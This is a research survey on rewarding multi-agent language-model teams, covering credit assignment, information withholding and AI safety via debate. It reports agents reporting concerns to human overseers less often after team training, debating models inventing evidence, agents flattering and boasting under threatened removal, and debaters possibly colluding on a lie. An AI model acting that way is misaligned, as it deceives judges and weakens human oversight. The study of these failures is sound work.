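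Someone also has to check whether answers were right, including some that the coordinator never used. The designer can check answers at random and scale up the rewards to keep the average incentive correct. But if the designer checks each answer with 10% probability, the rewards vary 15 to 30 times as much as with full checking, and on more than half of the questions nobody's answer gets checked. That could slow training.

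Honest confidence is also only as useful as the beliefs behind it. After the agents discussed their confidence with one another, their probabilities were much more accurate, but the documents chosen using them were worse, and a standard measure of search quality fell from 0.453 to 0.364. Discussion improved the average probability but did not preserve the differences the coordinator used to decide which agents to prefer.

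The most important assumption for sharing is that every agent's answer is already fixed when it states its confidence. In a real discussion, agents can improve each other's answers first. Suppose agent 1's answer has an 80% chance of being right and agent 2's has a 70% chance, and they compete for one place. Leaving aside the proper score, agent 1 wins the place and has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If agent 1 first sends agent 2 a fact that raises agent 2's chance to 90%, agent 2 wins the place instead. The team's chance of being right rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but agent 1's expected reward falls from 0.1 to 0.

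Agent 1 again has a reason to withhold the fact because Clarke's charge depends on the quality of agent 2's answer, which agent 1 can now affect. To prevent this, the designer would have to compare the team's result with the result of a discussion that agent 1 never joined. Agent 2's answer would then have a 70% chance of being right, so agent 1 would earn 0.2 if it shared the fact and 0.1 if it didn't. With six agents, this requires seven discussions per question, and random differences between them add noise to each agent's reward.

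## What happens when models are trained on individual or team rewards?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did before a high score. In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and a program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. If half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. Every word of a successful attempt becomes slightly more likely, including words that didn't help it succeed.

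A team reward applies the same advantage to every agent's words. If one of four agents sends an empty message and the team still gets the answer right, the update makes the empty message more likely. This error averages out over many attempts if empty messages are more common when the team fails, but larger teams need more attempts.

Agents can therefore learn slowly from a team reward even when it gives them the right incentive. The economic theory of teams omits this problem because it compares finished plans without considering how agents learn them.

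### Rewarding an agent for what the others do next

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained small models to discuss a question over several turns. In each turn, every agent answers after reading all the earlier answers, and a majority vote in the last turn settles the result. A separately trained model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is right. The reward for agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$ combines the verifier's score for that answer, $v_{t,a}$, with the average score of everyone's answers in each later turn:

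$$R_{t,a} = \frac{v_{t,a} + \gamma\,\bar v_{t+1} + \gamma^2\,\bar v_{t+2} + \dots}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots}$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets how much later turns count. Suppose there are three turns and $\gamma$ is 1. An agent whose first answer scores 0.4 but helps everyone reach 0.9 in both later turns earns (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.73 for that answer. If its first answer scores 0.6 and everyone stays at 0.6, it earns 0.60. An agent can therefore earn more for a doubtful answer that contains a useful step than for a safer answer that helps nobody. In the last turn, each agent is rewarded only for its own accuracy because no turns follow.

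The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on school mathematics and on judging whether one statement follows from another. Untrained agents gained nothing from extra turns, while trained agents improved with each one. The skill carried over between tasks. Three agents trained to judge statements solved 72.0% of the mathematics problems by the third turn, compared with 64.0% for untrained agents. Trained agents did no better than untrained ones when they answered alone, so the gain came from the discussion rather than better mathematics.

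When Park and colleagues trained the model to copy the best tenth of the untrained agents' discussions instead of training it on rewards, accuracy in the third turn fell by 11 points.

They trained the agents together because an agent that practises with a fixed partner may learn not to cooperate. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent that works alone has a 60% chance of being right in each of two turns. Offering an unfinished idea lowers its chance in the first turn to 40%, but if both agents offer ideas, both are certain to be right in the second. If the partner offers ideas with probability $\pi$, the agent's expected rewards over the two turns are

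$$\text{offering an idea: } 0.4 + \pi + 0.6\,(1-\pi), \qquad \text{working alone: } 1.2.$$

Offering an idea is worthwhile only if $\pi$ is at least one half. An agent that trains with a less cooperative partner learns to work alone, although both would receive a reward of 1.4 by cooperating. Each agent in this example is rewarded only for its own accuracy, so a separate accuracy reward can support cooperation if the agents adapt to each other. It doesn't guarantee it, because working alone is also the best response to a partner that works alone.

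Some versions of the reward added a bonus for switching to a right answer and a penalty for abandoning one. When both were made larger for cases where the majority was already right, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer shared by the majority fell from 5.3% of cases to 2.7%. Unlike a reward for agreement, this scheme gives an agent nothing for joining a wrong majority. The overall gain from such bonuses was modest.

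Park and colleagues also define two rewards that score only an agent's own answers, one for the current turn and one for the current and all later turns. The second could still encourage sharing, because if agent 1's evidence helps agent 2 spot a mistake, agent 2's reply may improve agent 1's next answer. The main experiments don't compare these rewards with the formula above, so they don't show how much it helps to also reward an agent for its teammates' accuracy. The training details also mention a reward based on an agent's own answers, so it is unclear which reward produced the results.

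### Why one agent stopped contributing

ReMA trains two agents, one that plans and checks the work and one that carries it out. They take turns, and both learn from a single reward for the final answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made the agent carrying out the work lazy. It often left its turn blank or repeated the plan, and the planner did the mathematics instead.

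To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but the second agent's fell almost to zero as training went on. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructing the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but didn't restore the balance of influence between them.

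Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to a detail of the training formula rather than to the team reward itself. The formula divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate. Suppose two successful attempts begin with the same plan, and one takes two turns while the other takes four. Each turn gets half of the advantage in the short attempt but only a quarter in the long one. The update therefore reinforces the reply that led to the short conversation twice as strongly as the one that led to the long conversation. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so the model learnt to produce more such replies.

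This explanation is incomplete. The same division also pushes twice as hard against a short attempt that fails, so it favours short conversations only among successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that it favours them among failures too, but that doesn't follow from their own inequality. Removing the division solved only part of the problem.

They therefore added two rewards. One credits each message for its influence on the next, and reduces noise by averaging that influence over similar messages in other attempts. The other is for a new option that lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a point if hiding the old work makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and loses a point if hiding it has the opposite effect.

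The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, with all three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Putting the division back lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the hardest large set of problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and removing the credit for influence lowered it to 45.3%. A persuasive mistake also changes the next message and earns this credit, so the credit works only alongside a reward for the right answer.

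The lazy agent gained nothing by leaving its turn blank, because the reward included no penalty for effort and both agents used the same weights. It was therefore not free-riding in Holmström's sense. The experiment shows that training on a team reward can produce idleness through a biased or noisy update, even when idleness benefits no agent.

### A team reward without individual credit

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained much larger teams on one shared reward, and the agents increasingly helped and checked each other. One copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acted as chief executive, hired up to eight other copies and gave each a role, such as data engineer. The agents posted messages, shared files and could read the full record of one another's work. Training covered 147 kinds of task, including software projects, scientific research and financial simulations.

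The training program adds up all the agents' rewards and applies the same advantage to every word that any of them wrote, without estimating who contributed what. The only individual signals are small penalties for errors such as malformed commands.

After 200 training updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training tasks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of teams in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The reward favoured moderate coordination, since teams that hardly coordinated and teams that coordinated heavily both scored below average.

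Several features of the training may explain why these agents didn't become idle. Each update used between 200 and 900 groups of 16 attempts, which averages out much of the noise. The program also stopped every attempt after a fixed time, two hours at first and just over five by the end. A deadline makes teammates valuable because a team working in parallel can earn more reward before time runs out. A separate penalty for hiring too few agents pushed the model towards using a team, so the hiring is not evidence that the shared reward produced teamwork.

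Zarov and colleagues had some reason to expect success. In experiments they cite with the video game StarCraft, agents trained only on a team reward matched those trained with elaborate methods of assigning individual credit. The developers of Kimi K2.5 had been more cautious with language models. They trained only the coordinating agent and left the others unchanged, because they couldn't tell which agents deserved the credit.

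Accuracy improved on some tests but not others. A team of eight hired agents scored 39.0% on a set of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent, but scored lower than one agent on a test of command-line work (41.6% against 48.3%). Much of the gain came from extra computation. A single agent made to write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Eight agents that never communicated, with another copy choosing the best of their answers, scored within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed, as it finished in about a third of the time taken by the single agent that wrote as much.

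These results are evidence against the idea that team rewards generally make agents idle, but they are much weaker evidence about withholding information. An agent could open any teammate's full record, so a fact one agent didn't mention was still available to the others. Zarov and colleagues also didn't train a comparison team on individual rewards.

### Cooperation outside the trained team

The shared reward didn't make the model cooperate reliably in other settings. Zarov and colleagues tested it in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a common pot. Average contributions rose from 49% of a player's money early in training to 81% halfway through, then fell to about half by the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

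In another game, eight players each chose between a safe payoff and a higher one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing the cooperative option fell from 98% to 56%. The agents wrote more about the risk that others wouldn't join in, but their stated reasons didn't become more selfish.

Agents also became less likely to inform people outside the team. In one scenario, they could take control away from a human committee or report a concern to an independent inspector. No agent took control. At least one agent filed a report in every run early in training, but from the halfway point on, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero, although the agents still refused to take part. In a scenario about a falsified safety report, the share of agents that told the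 regulator fell from 68% to less than 40% and then partly recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, a team reward can increase help among teammates without making agents more open in general. A designer who wants agents to report to people would have to reward that reporting too.

### Paying for each message in bits

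Chen and colleagues instead rewarded individual messages, in a method called CoSIR. They built a task simple enough for a program to calculate the value of each message. A table rates four options on five attributes, each as −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is the right answer. Two to four agents each see part of the table and discuss it in ordinary language. In nearly half the tables, the ratings that all the agents see favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile.

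For each agent, the program works out the probability $P_i$ that an ideal reasoner with the same ratings would give to the right option. It then calculates the team's surprisal, which measures how far the agents' evidence is from identifying that option:

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i.$$

If agent 1 shares a rating that raises this probability from ¼ to ½ for each of two teammates, their combined surprisal falls from 4 bits to 2, so the message is worth 2 bits. The program multiplies this by 0.7, because listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages, and subtracts 0.01 for the burden of reading the message, so agent 1 receives 1.39.

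Further rules cover cases in which this value alone would reward the wrong behaviour:

- A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the agent found it in its own part of the table or heard it from another agent. An invented rating loses at least 0.05, even if it happens to be right.
- A true rating sometimes points the listeners towards the wrong option until they hear the rest. The sender then loses only the 0.01 reading charge.
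- A question earns what a truthful reply would be worth, up to 2 bits. An agent loses 0.10 each time it takes a turn and leaves an answerable question unanswered.
- In private, each agent picks an option and adds up the ratings it knows. It earns more for the option its evidence supports and for correct totals, whether or not that option is the right one.

The training setup combines a contribution reward for messages with an individual reward for using the evidence well. It also directly penalizes one kind of withholding, ignoring a question.

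Rewarding immediate changes in probability can encourage agents to wait until someone else has revealed a matching fact. CoSIR largely avoids this by comparing alternative messages at the same point in the conversation and crediting each statement only with its immediate effect. An agent that holds back a rating gets no credit for the larger reward it might collect later. However, the first agent to send a fact still earns nothing for it if the fact becomes useful only when another agent adds to it.

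Chen and colleagues compared this method with training on the team's final outcome alone, using the same task and starting models. They then tested the models on seven other collaborative tasks, including HiddenBench. The table shows the change in the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

| Model | Trained on the team outcome | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11.1 | +31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.7 | +24.7 |
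| Gemma-3-4B | +3.1 | +27.9 |

Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.6 points per task when trained with CoSIR and 1.6 when trained on the team outcome. On HiddenBench, it scored 64.2% untrained, 67.3% after training on the team outcome and 75.0% after training with CoSIR. Gemma-3-4B, however, did slightly better on HiddenBench after training on the team outcome than with CoSIR.

The comparison mainly shows how quickly a model learns from each reward. Training consisted of three rounds of 60 conversations. Each conversation produces only one team outcome, whereas CoSIR scores 16 alternative messages at every turn. A team reward may need far more attempts, and Avalon-M1 had many more. Both results can therefore be right, since individual credit helped greatly when training was short and a large training run succeeded without it.

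### Did the agents share more?

For Qwen3-8B, CoSIR training increased the share of private facts that agents disclosed on HiddenBench from 68.5% to 74.3%. The agents also disclosed facts earlier, sharing 69.0% of them in their first message, up from 61.1%. The other two models improved by 5 to 9 points from much lower levels.

A separate check found no reduction in withholding. A language model labelled the failures in conversations from three of the tasks. Across the three trained models, it found withholding in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% afterwards. Other failures became less common. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without a clarification they needed in 32.0%, down from 36.4%.

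These figures are compatible because one counts facts and the other counts conversations. If four agents each disclosed one fact, independently and at these rates, the four facts would all be disclosed in about 22% of discussions before training and 30% afterwards, so most discussions would still lack at least one.

The count of disclosed facts is also rough. It includes a fact only if the message contains at least 60% of the fact's main words, so it may miss paraphrases. Before training, Qwen3-4B disclosed only 24.5% of its facts by this measure but scored as well on HiddenBench as Qwen3-8B.

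Chen and colleagues report these behaviours only for the untrained and CoSIR models. The results therefore don't show whether training on the team outcome also made agents more open, which the hypothesis about team rewards requires.

### When is individual credit worth its cost?

Deshmukh and colleagues studied the effect of team size in a simulation where agents took turns choosing one of four actions and received a shared reward. Some agents learnt directly from the team's score. Others learnt from an estimate of their own contribution, which the COSAC method calculated from the same attempts. A third group learnt from contributions that the program measured by rerunning the rest of the task with different actions. The table shows how far the average reward during training fell short of the best possible.

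| Agents | Team score | Estimated contribution | Contribution from reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

Individual credit slightly slowed learning with two agents, made almost no difference with four and clearly helped with ten. Reruns did worst at every group size because all the methods had the same limit on scored attempts, so scoring a rerun left fewer scores for new attempts.

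Training on a bad estimate of each agent's contribution can also be worse than using the team score alone. In a two-agent game where the reward depended only on how the two actions matched, the shortfall was 0.104 with the team score. It rose to 0.144 when the estimate treated the agents' contributions as separate, and fell to 0.084 when the estimate allowed for pairs of actions. In a hidden profile, the value of evidence also often depends on how the pieces fit together.

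The researchers then trained four small language models to answer ten science questions in turn, each reading the earlier agents' reasoning. They mixed individual correctness with correct consensus:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{ind}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{cons}}.$$

The consensus part rewards agreement only when the agents agree on the right answer. Every agent received the same reward at each setting, so changing the mixture changed the kind of team success that was rewarded and did not compare individual rewards with team rewards. The table compares learning directly from that shared reward with learning from the estimated contributions.

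| Reward | Average during training, team score | Average during training, estimated contribution | Final reward, team score | Final reward, estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus only ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Half of each ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness only ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

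Individual credit helped most when success required the agents to agree on the right answer. When the reward depended only on individual correctness, the final reward was slightly higher without individual credit, but the difference was within the margin of error. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each setting rewards something different. The researchers picked ten questions on which the agents initially disagreed and measured learning on those same questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents learnt to collaborate in general.

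A coding experiment gave a less certain result. A planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finisher worked in sequence, and only the final program received a score. Individual credit reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, but it did better on only four of the ten tasks, worse on four and the same on two. One task produced most of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the benefit of individual credit was mostly faster learning.

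How a designer calculates contributions also determines what the agents learn to share. CoSIR can calculate the value of a message because its program has access to the whole table. In ordinary work, a designer would have to guess how useful a fact is to each listener. The method from Deshmukh and colleagues needs only the final score, but it sorts written messages into groups and estimates the value of each group. If a message with a decisive fact lands in the same group as one without it, the estimate can't reward the agent for including the fact.

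### What shared weights change

ReMA, Avalon-M1 and CoSIR use one set of weights for all their agents, so training in one role can affect the others. The roles can still diverge because each agent has its own instructions and history. In ReMA, the planner gained influence while the other agent lost it, even though both were the same model. Park et al. and Deshmukh et al. instead gave each agent its own small set of trainable weights on top of a common model.

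Whether agents that share weights have a common interest depends on which reward the program applies to each agent's words. In the earlier contest, agent 1's expected reward is 0.55 if it withholds its evidence and 0.50 if it shares. If the program trains agent 1's words on agent 1's own reward, the update favours withholding. Because the weights are shared, every copy learns to withhold, and the pair's average accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

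If the program instead adds the two agents' rewards together and applies the sum to all their words, the agents learn nothing from the contest, because the rewards always total 1 and no attempt scores above the average. If it adds separate accuracy rewards, the sum is higher whenever one agent helps another to be right, so agents that appear to have individual rewards are actually learning from a team reward. A report that gives only the reward formula can therefore leave out whether the program adds the rewards together, which determines whether training encourages sharing.

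None of these five experiments trained the same models on the same task under separate, relative and team rewards. CoSIR comes closest, but it compares a detailed reward for messages and answers with a single team-outcome reward, not individual accuracy with team accuracy. The rating-table task would suit a fuller test because its program already tracks which ratings each agent has and which it passes on. Researchers could reward each agent for its own final answer, its score relative to the others, or the group's answer, and count how many ratings the agents share in each case. The relative reward is the largest gap because none of the five experiments used one, although researchers who train models to win debates do.

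## Should agents that debate or check each other be rewarded as opponents or as colleagues?

A relative reward discourages an agent from helping its rival, but can also encourage it to tell a judge what the rival got wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this incentive to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum because one agent's win is the other's loss.

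The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each has a reason to mention what the other left out, and the judge needs to assess only the last point in the argument.

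The same method can check work that is too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. Bob picks the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For some problems, however, Bob could need exponentially many steps to work out which half is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

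In a debate, unlike in an ordinary contest, both answers are fixed before the evidence comes out, so a debater can reveal its evidence without improving its rival's answer. But this also keeps debaters from learning from each other. If Alice hears Bob's case for Bali and switches her answer to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice.

### What an opponent can expose

Suppose two agents advise a judge about a program that has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault. Agent 1 has to argue for releasing it, and agent 2 has to argue against releasing it. Engineers have tested 80% of such programs, and the test always gives the right result. An agent that has the test log can show it to the judge but can't forge one. Agent 1 therefore shows the log only if the program passed.

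If neither agent shows a log, a trusting judge assumes that nobody ran the test and decides by tossing a coin. A sceptical judge assumes that the program is faulty. The table shows how often each judge is right.

| Who has the log | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 | 70% | 90% |
| Both agents | 90% | 90% |

The program fails the test in 40% of cases. If only agent 1 has the log, it hides these failures and the trusting judge gets half of them wrong. Agent 2 reveals the failures if it also has the log. The remaining 10% of errors concern programs that nobody tested.

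The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the general problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is sophisticated, knows what an interested party wants and knows what evidence that party could have. The sceptical judge meets these conditions. Competition isn't generally enough for a less capable judge, because the competitors may all prefer to hide the same fact. It does help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

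An opponent without the log can still point out that agent 1 hasn't shown one. This could make a trusting judge sceptical and raise its accuracy from 70% to 90%. But if engineers tested only 20% of programs, the same remark would raise accuracy from 55% to 60%, because a missing log would usually mean that nobody had tested the program. Irving and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two agents debate the result of a coin toss that nobody reveals to the judge.

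Agent 1 hides the failed test only because it has to argue for release. In the original proposal, agents choose their own answers and may agree, so an agent with a failed test would do best to answer "faulty" and show the log. Many experiments instead assign the sides, which forces one agent to defend a wrong answer. These experiments test whether a judge can catch a determined liar, but they don't show how often agents would lie if they could choose their answers.

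Rewarding agents as opponents works badly when the judge needs facts from both sides. In the evacuation task, suppose the agent arguing for the bridge knows how high the river is and its opponent knows that the dam is about to release water. The opponent reveals the release, but that alone doesn't rule out the bridge, and the first agent keeps quiet about the river. Two colleagues rewarded for the right answer would both gain by sharing what they know.

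### Why advocates may search harder

Opposition can also affect how hard agents look for evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole developed a theory of why organisations use people who each argue for one cause instead of a neutral investigator. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (2003), the theory's central idea is that two conflicting pieces of information cancel out, so an investigator who has found one may not want to find the other.

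Suppose a company may replace its database with X or Y. Searching for evidence in favour of either one costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The company switches if it receives evidence for only one of them, and otherwise keeps its current database. It can base payments on its decision but not on the evidence.

If the company pays a single investigator 4 for a decision to switch, the investigator stops after finding evidence for X. Searching for evidence on Y would cost 1 and could only endanger the payment. An investigator that did find both pieces would do best to hide one.

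The company could instead hire two advocates and pay each 4 if its option wins. An advocate wins if its search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 25% of the time, so the expected payment of 1 just covers the cost of its search. Both options then get a proper investigation, and the company pays no more on average than the searches cost.

This no longer works if the advocates can see each other's results. Once Y's advocate has found evidence, X's advocate can at best make the company keep its present database. That outcome earns X's advocate nothing, so it stops searching. *Sequential Advocacy* studies how one agent's findings affect the other's effort.

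A zero-sum reward would keep both agents searching. If each agent receives +2 when its option wins, −2 when the other's wins and 0 otherwise, a successful search always raises its reward by 2, by turning a loss into a draw or a draw into a win. The expected gain of 1 makes searching worthwhile whatever the other agent has found. People would refuse to work on these terms because their average pay would be zero, but a training program can use negative rewards.

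The argument for advocates is weaker if a designer can directly reward agents for useful evidence, as contribution rewards do. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to payments based on the information provided, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. That saving might not apply to AI agents, which don't have to be paid to take the job.

### The evidence for collaboration

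Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competition makes debates less informative. They asked pairs of models to decide whether another model's response contained an error. The responses came from three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking facts and deciding whether a question was answerable. They compared three kinds of debate:

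- In competitive debate, the two models had to defend opposite verdicts before a judge.
- In consensus debate, they revised their answers towards agreement.
- In collaborative debate, called ColMAD, the instructions told each model to add what the other had missed, accept its correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. The models also stated their confidence, and the system checked that their quotations matched the source.

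The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines recall (the share of real errors that the judge finds) with precision (the share of its reported errors that are real), and gives more weight to recall. In methods that used a judge, the first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
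| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than collaboration or consensus-seeking, but collaboration beat consensus-seeking by less than three points. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with a weak partner, the pair did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. In the transcripts, competing models invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while models seeking consensus mostly repeated each other.

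ColMAD scored higher than competitive debate for every pair of models, even when Chen, Niu and colleagues let competitive debate skip the cases where the two models already agreed. ColMAD skips those cases by design, which could have given it an unfair advantage, and competitive debate did improve when it skipped them too.

The emphasis on recall matters more. Precision and recall can be calculated separately for the first pair, using other published scores from a single fact-checking run.

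| Method | Real errors found | Reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88% | 66% |
| Competitive | 62% | 70% |
| Collaborative | 94% | 63% |

Competition led the judge to overlook errors, while collaboration led it to report more errors, including more false ones. The F2 score favors collaboration here because it penalizes missed errors more than false reports. If 60% of the responses contained an error, a judge that called every response wrong would have an F2 score of 88. The results therefore support collaboration when the designer's main concern is missed errors, but they don't show that it made the judge better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

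The experiment also changed more than the debaters' goals, and checking quotations could make competing models more honest too. The results come from prompting models rather than training them on different rewards.

### Can a debate become empty talk?

Chen, Niu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If each competing debater always claims to have overwhelming evidence, the judge learns nothing and ignores them both, so neither gains by saying anything else. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. A perfectly rational judge can always ignore a debate, so the worst equilibrium for that judge is exactly as good as having no debate. The researchers prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as no debate, and better if its messages carry new information.

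But the proof compares the worst equilibrium under competition with the best one under collaboration. It also assumes that collaborators are rewarded for the information their messages carry about the right answer, which a designer can't measure without knowing the answer or estimating it. If the collaborators were instead rewarded as a team when the judge is right, they could babble too, just as agents with common interests can end up ignoring each other's messages.

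The argument applies best to claims that anyone can make whether or not they are true. A debater that can show a real test log has a way to win that its opponent can't imitate, provided the judge pays attention to logs. Chen, Niu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which competitive debate was informative, but argue that competition alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Threatening the loser

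Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the competition harsher in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on questions together over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers used the prompt to tell the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that losers would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. In some runs, a fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

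The table shows results for difficult search questions and persuasive essays. For the conduct score, another language model rated how often the agents boasted, attacked each other, used inflammatory language or flattered, with higher scores meaning more often. Factuality runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | Search accuracy | Search conduct | Essay factuality | Essay conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 24% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
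| Threat of removal | 20% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Threat and fair judge | 10% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The threat did the most damage on essays, which have no single right answer. Factuality also fell on research proposals, another open-ended task, from 0.28 to 0.10. Boasting increased the most, and the agents drifted off topic in 81% of essay debates, compared with 15% without the threat.

Less hostile agents weren't always more accurate. On search questions, the fair judge nearly eliminated the extra hostility, but accuracy fell by half. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

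Other kinds of feedback caused different problems. A judge that favoured particular agents encouraged flattery. When the agents voted on the worst proposal, they competed less aggressively overall but criticised others more in later rounds to save themselves.

These results are more a warning about dramatic prompts than a test of zero-sum rewards. The prompt combined a relative payoff with a threat of removal, so their effects can't be separated. The experiment also didn't train the agents, so they couldn't learn whether boasting helped them win.

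### Choosing a rule for the winner

A judge can choose the winner of a debate by a rule announced in advance, rather than by which side sounds more convincing. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask what that rule should be, assuming that both debaters care only about winning and that the judge can check the evidence.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually raised or lowered productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical cases and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which and has time to read just four cases from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the number submitted who has more.

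The politician can instead test how much choice each economist has. Suppose the politician randomly ranks all the possible submissions for each side and declares that the highest-ranked submission wins. If each economist submits one case, the economist with fewer cases wins with probability

$$\frac{8}{8+32} = 20\%.$$

If each economist submits a set of four, the one on the wrong side has 70 possible sets and the other has 35,960. The chance that the wrong side wins falls to 70/36,030, or about 0.2%, so a moderate difference in evidence becomes much easier to detect.

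The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's cases. The politician randomly highlights about one in 220 possible sets, and a highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. On average, the economist with more cases has 162 highlighted sets, while the other has 0.3. If both submit highlighted sets, a table filled in at random and announced in advance decides the winner. Knowing the other's cases, the economist with more cases can almost always find a set that beats everything the other could submit. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind chooses the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

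That strategy requires each side to know what the other could say. Without this knowledge, giving the right side more evidence can make the judge less accurate. Suppose, in a game based on rock, paper, scissors, that the agent that should win has only the move that beats its opponent's. The judge can then choose correctly every time. If that agent has all three moves but can't see which one its opponent has, it may choose the wrong one, and no rule can reduce the judge's error below one sixth.

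These rules measure how much evidence each side has, not how strong it is. They fail if the wrong side has many weak cases and the right side has one decisive document. They can also be impractical. The politician's rule has to cover about 65 million possible submissions from each side, and deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known.

### When an agent might deceive

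The experiments that favour collaboration mostly use models with no known aim of fooling the judge. A cooperative instruction can help such models share what they know, but it gives a deceptive agent no reason to be honest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour but rejected the idea, because a judge that can't recognise honesty might reward two agents for colluding to support the same lie.

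Rewarding agents as opponents works against deception only under certain conditions. If one debater is much more capable than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of one model solves this, but copies may also overlook the same mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that perfectly combining two different models would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, so a copy, though the most evenly matched opponent, may not be the most likely to notice a mistake.

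Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity from earlier turns. This would make intentional lies easy to discover, though the debater who discovered one would still have to convince the judge. They warn that training could cycle between honesty and lying, because once both agents are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, which would let lying win again.

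Debaters trained to win provide more direct evidence than prompted ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to argue about questions on a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Training the models to win debates made the judge more accurate, but training them to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. This suggests the opponent made the training useful, at least where both sides could read and quote the same text.

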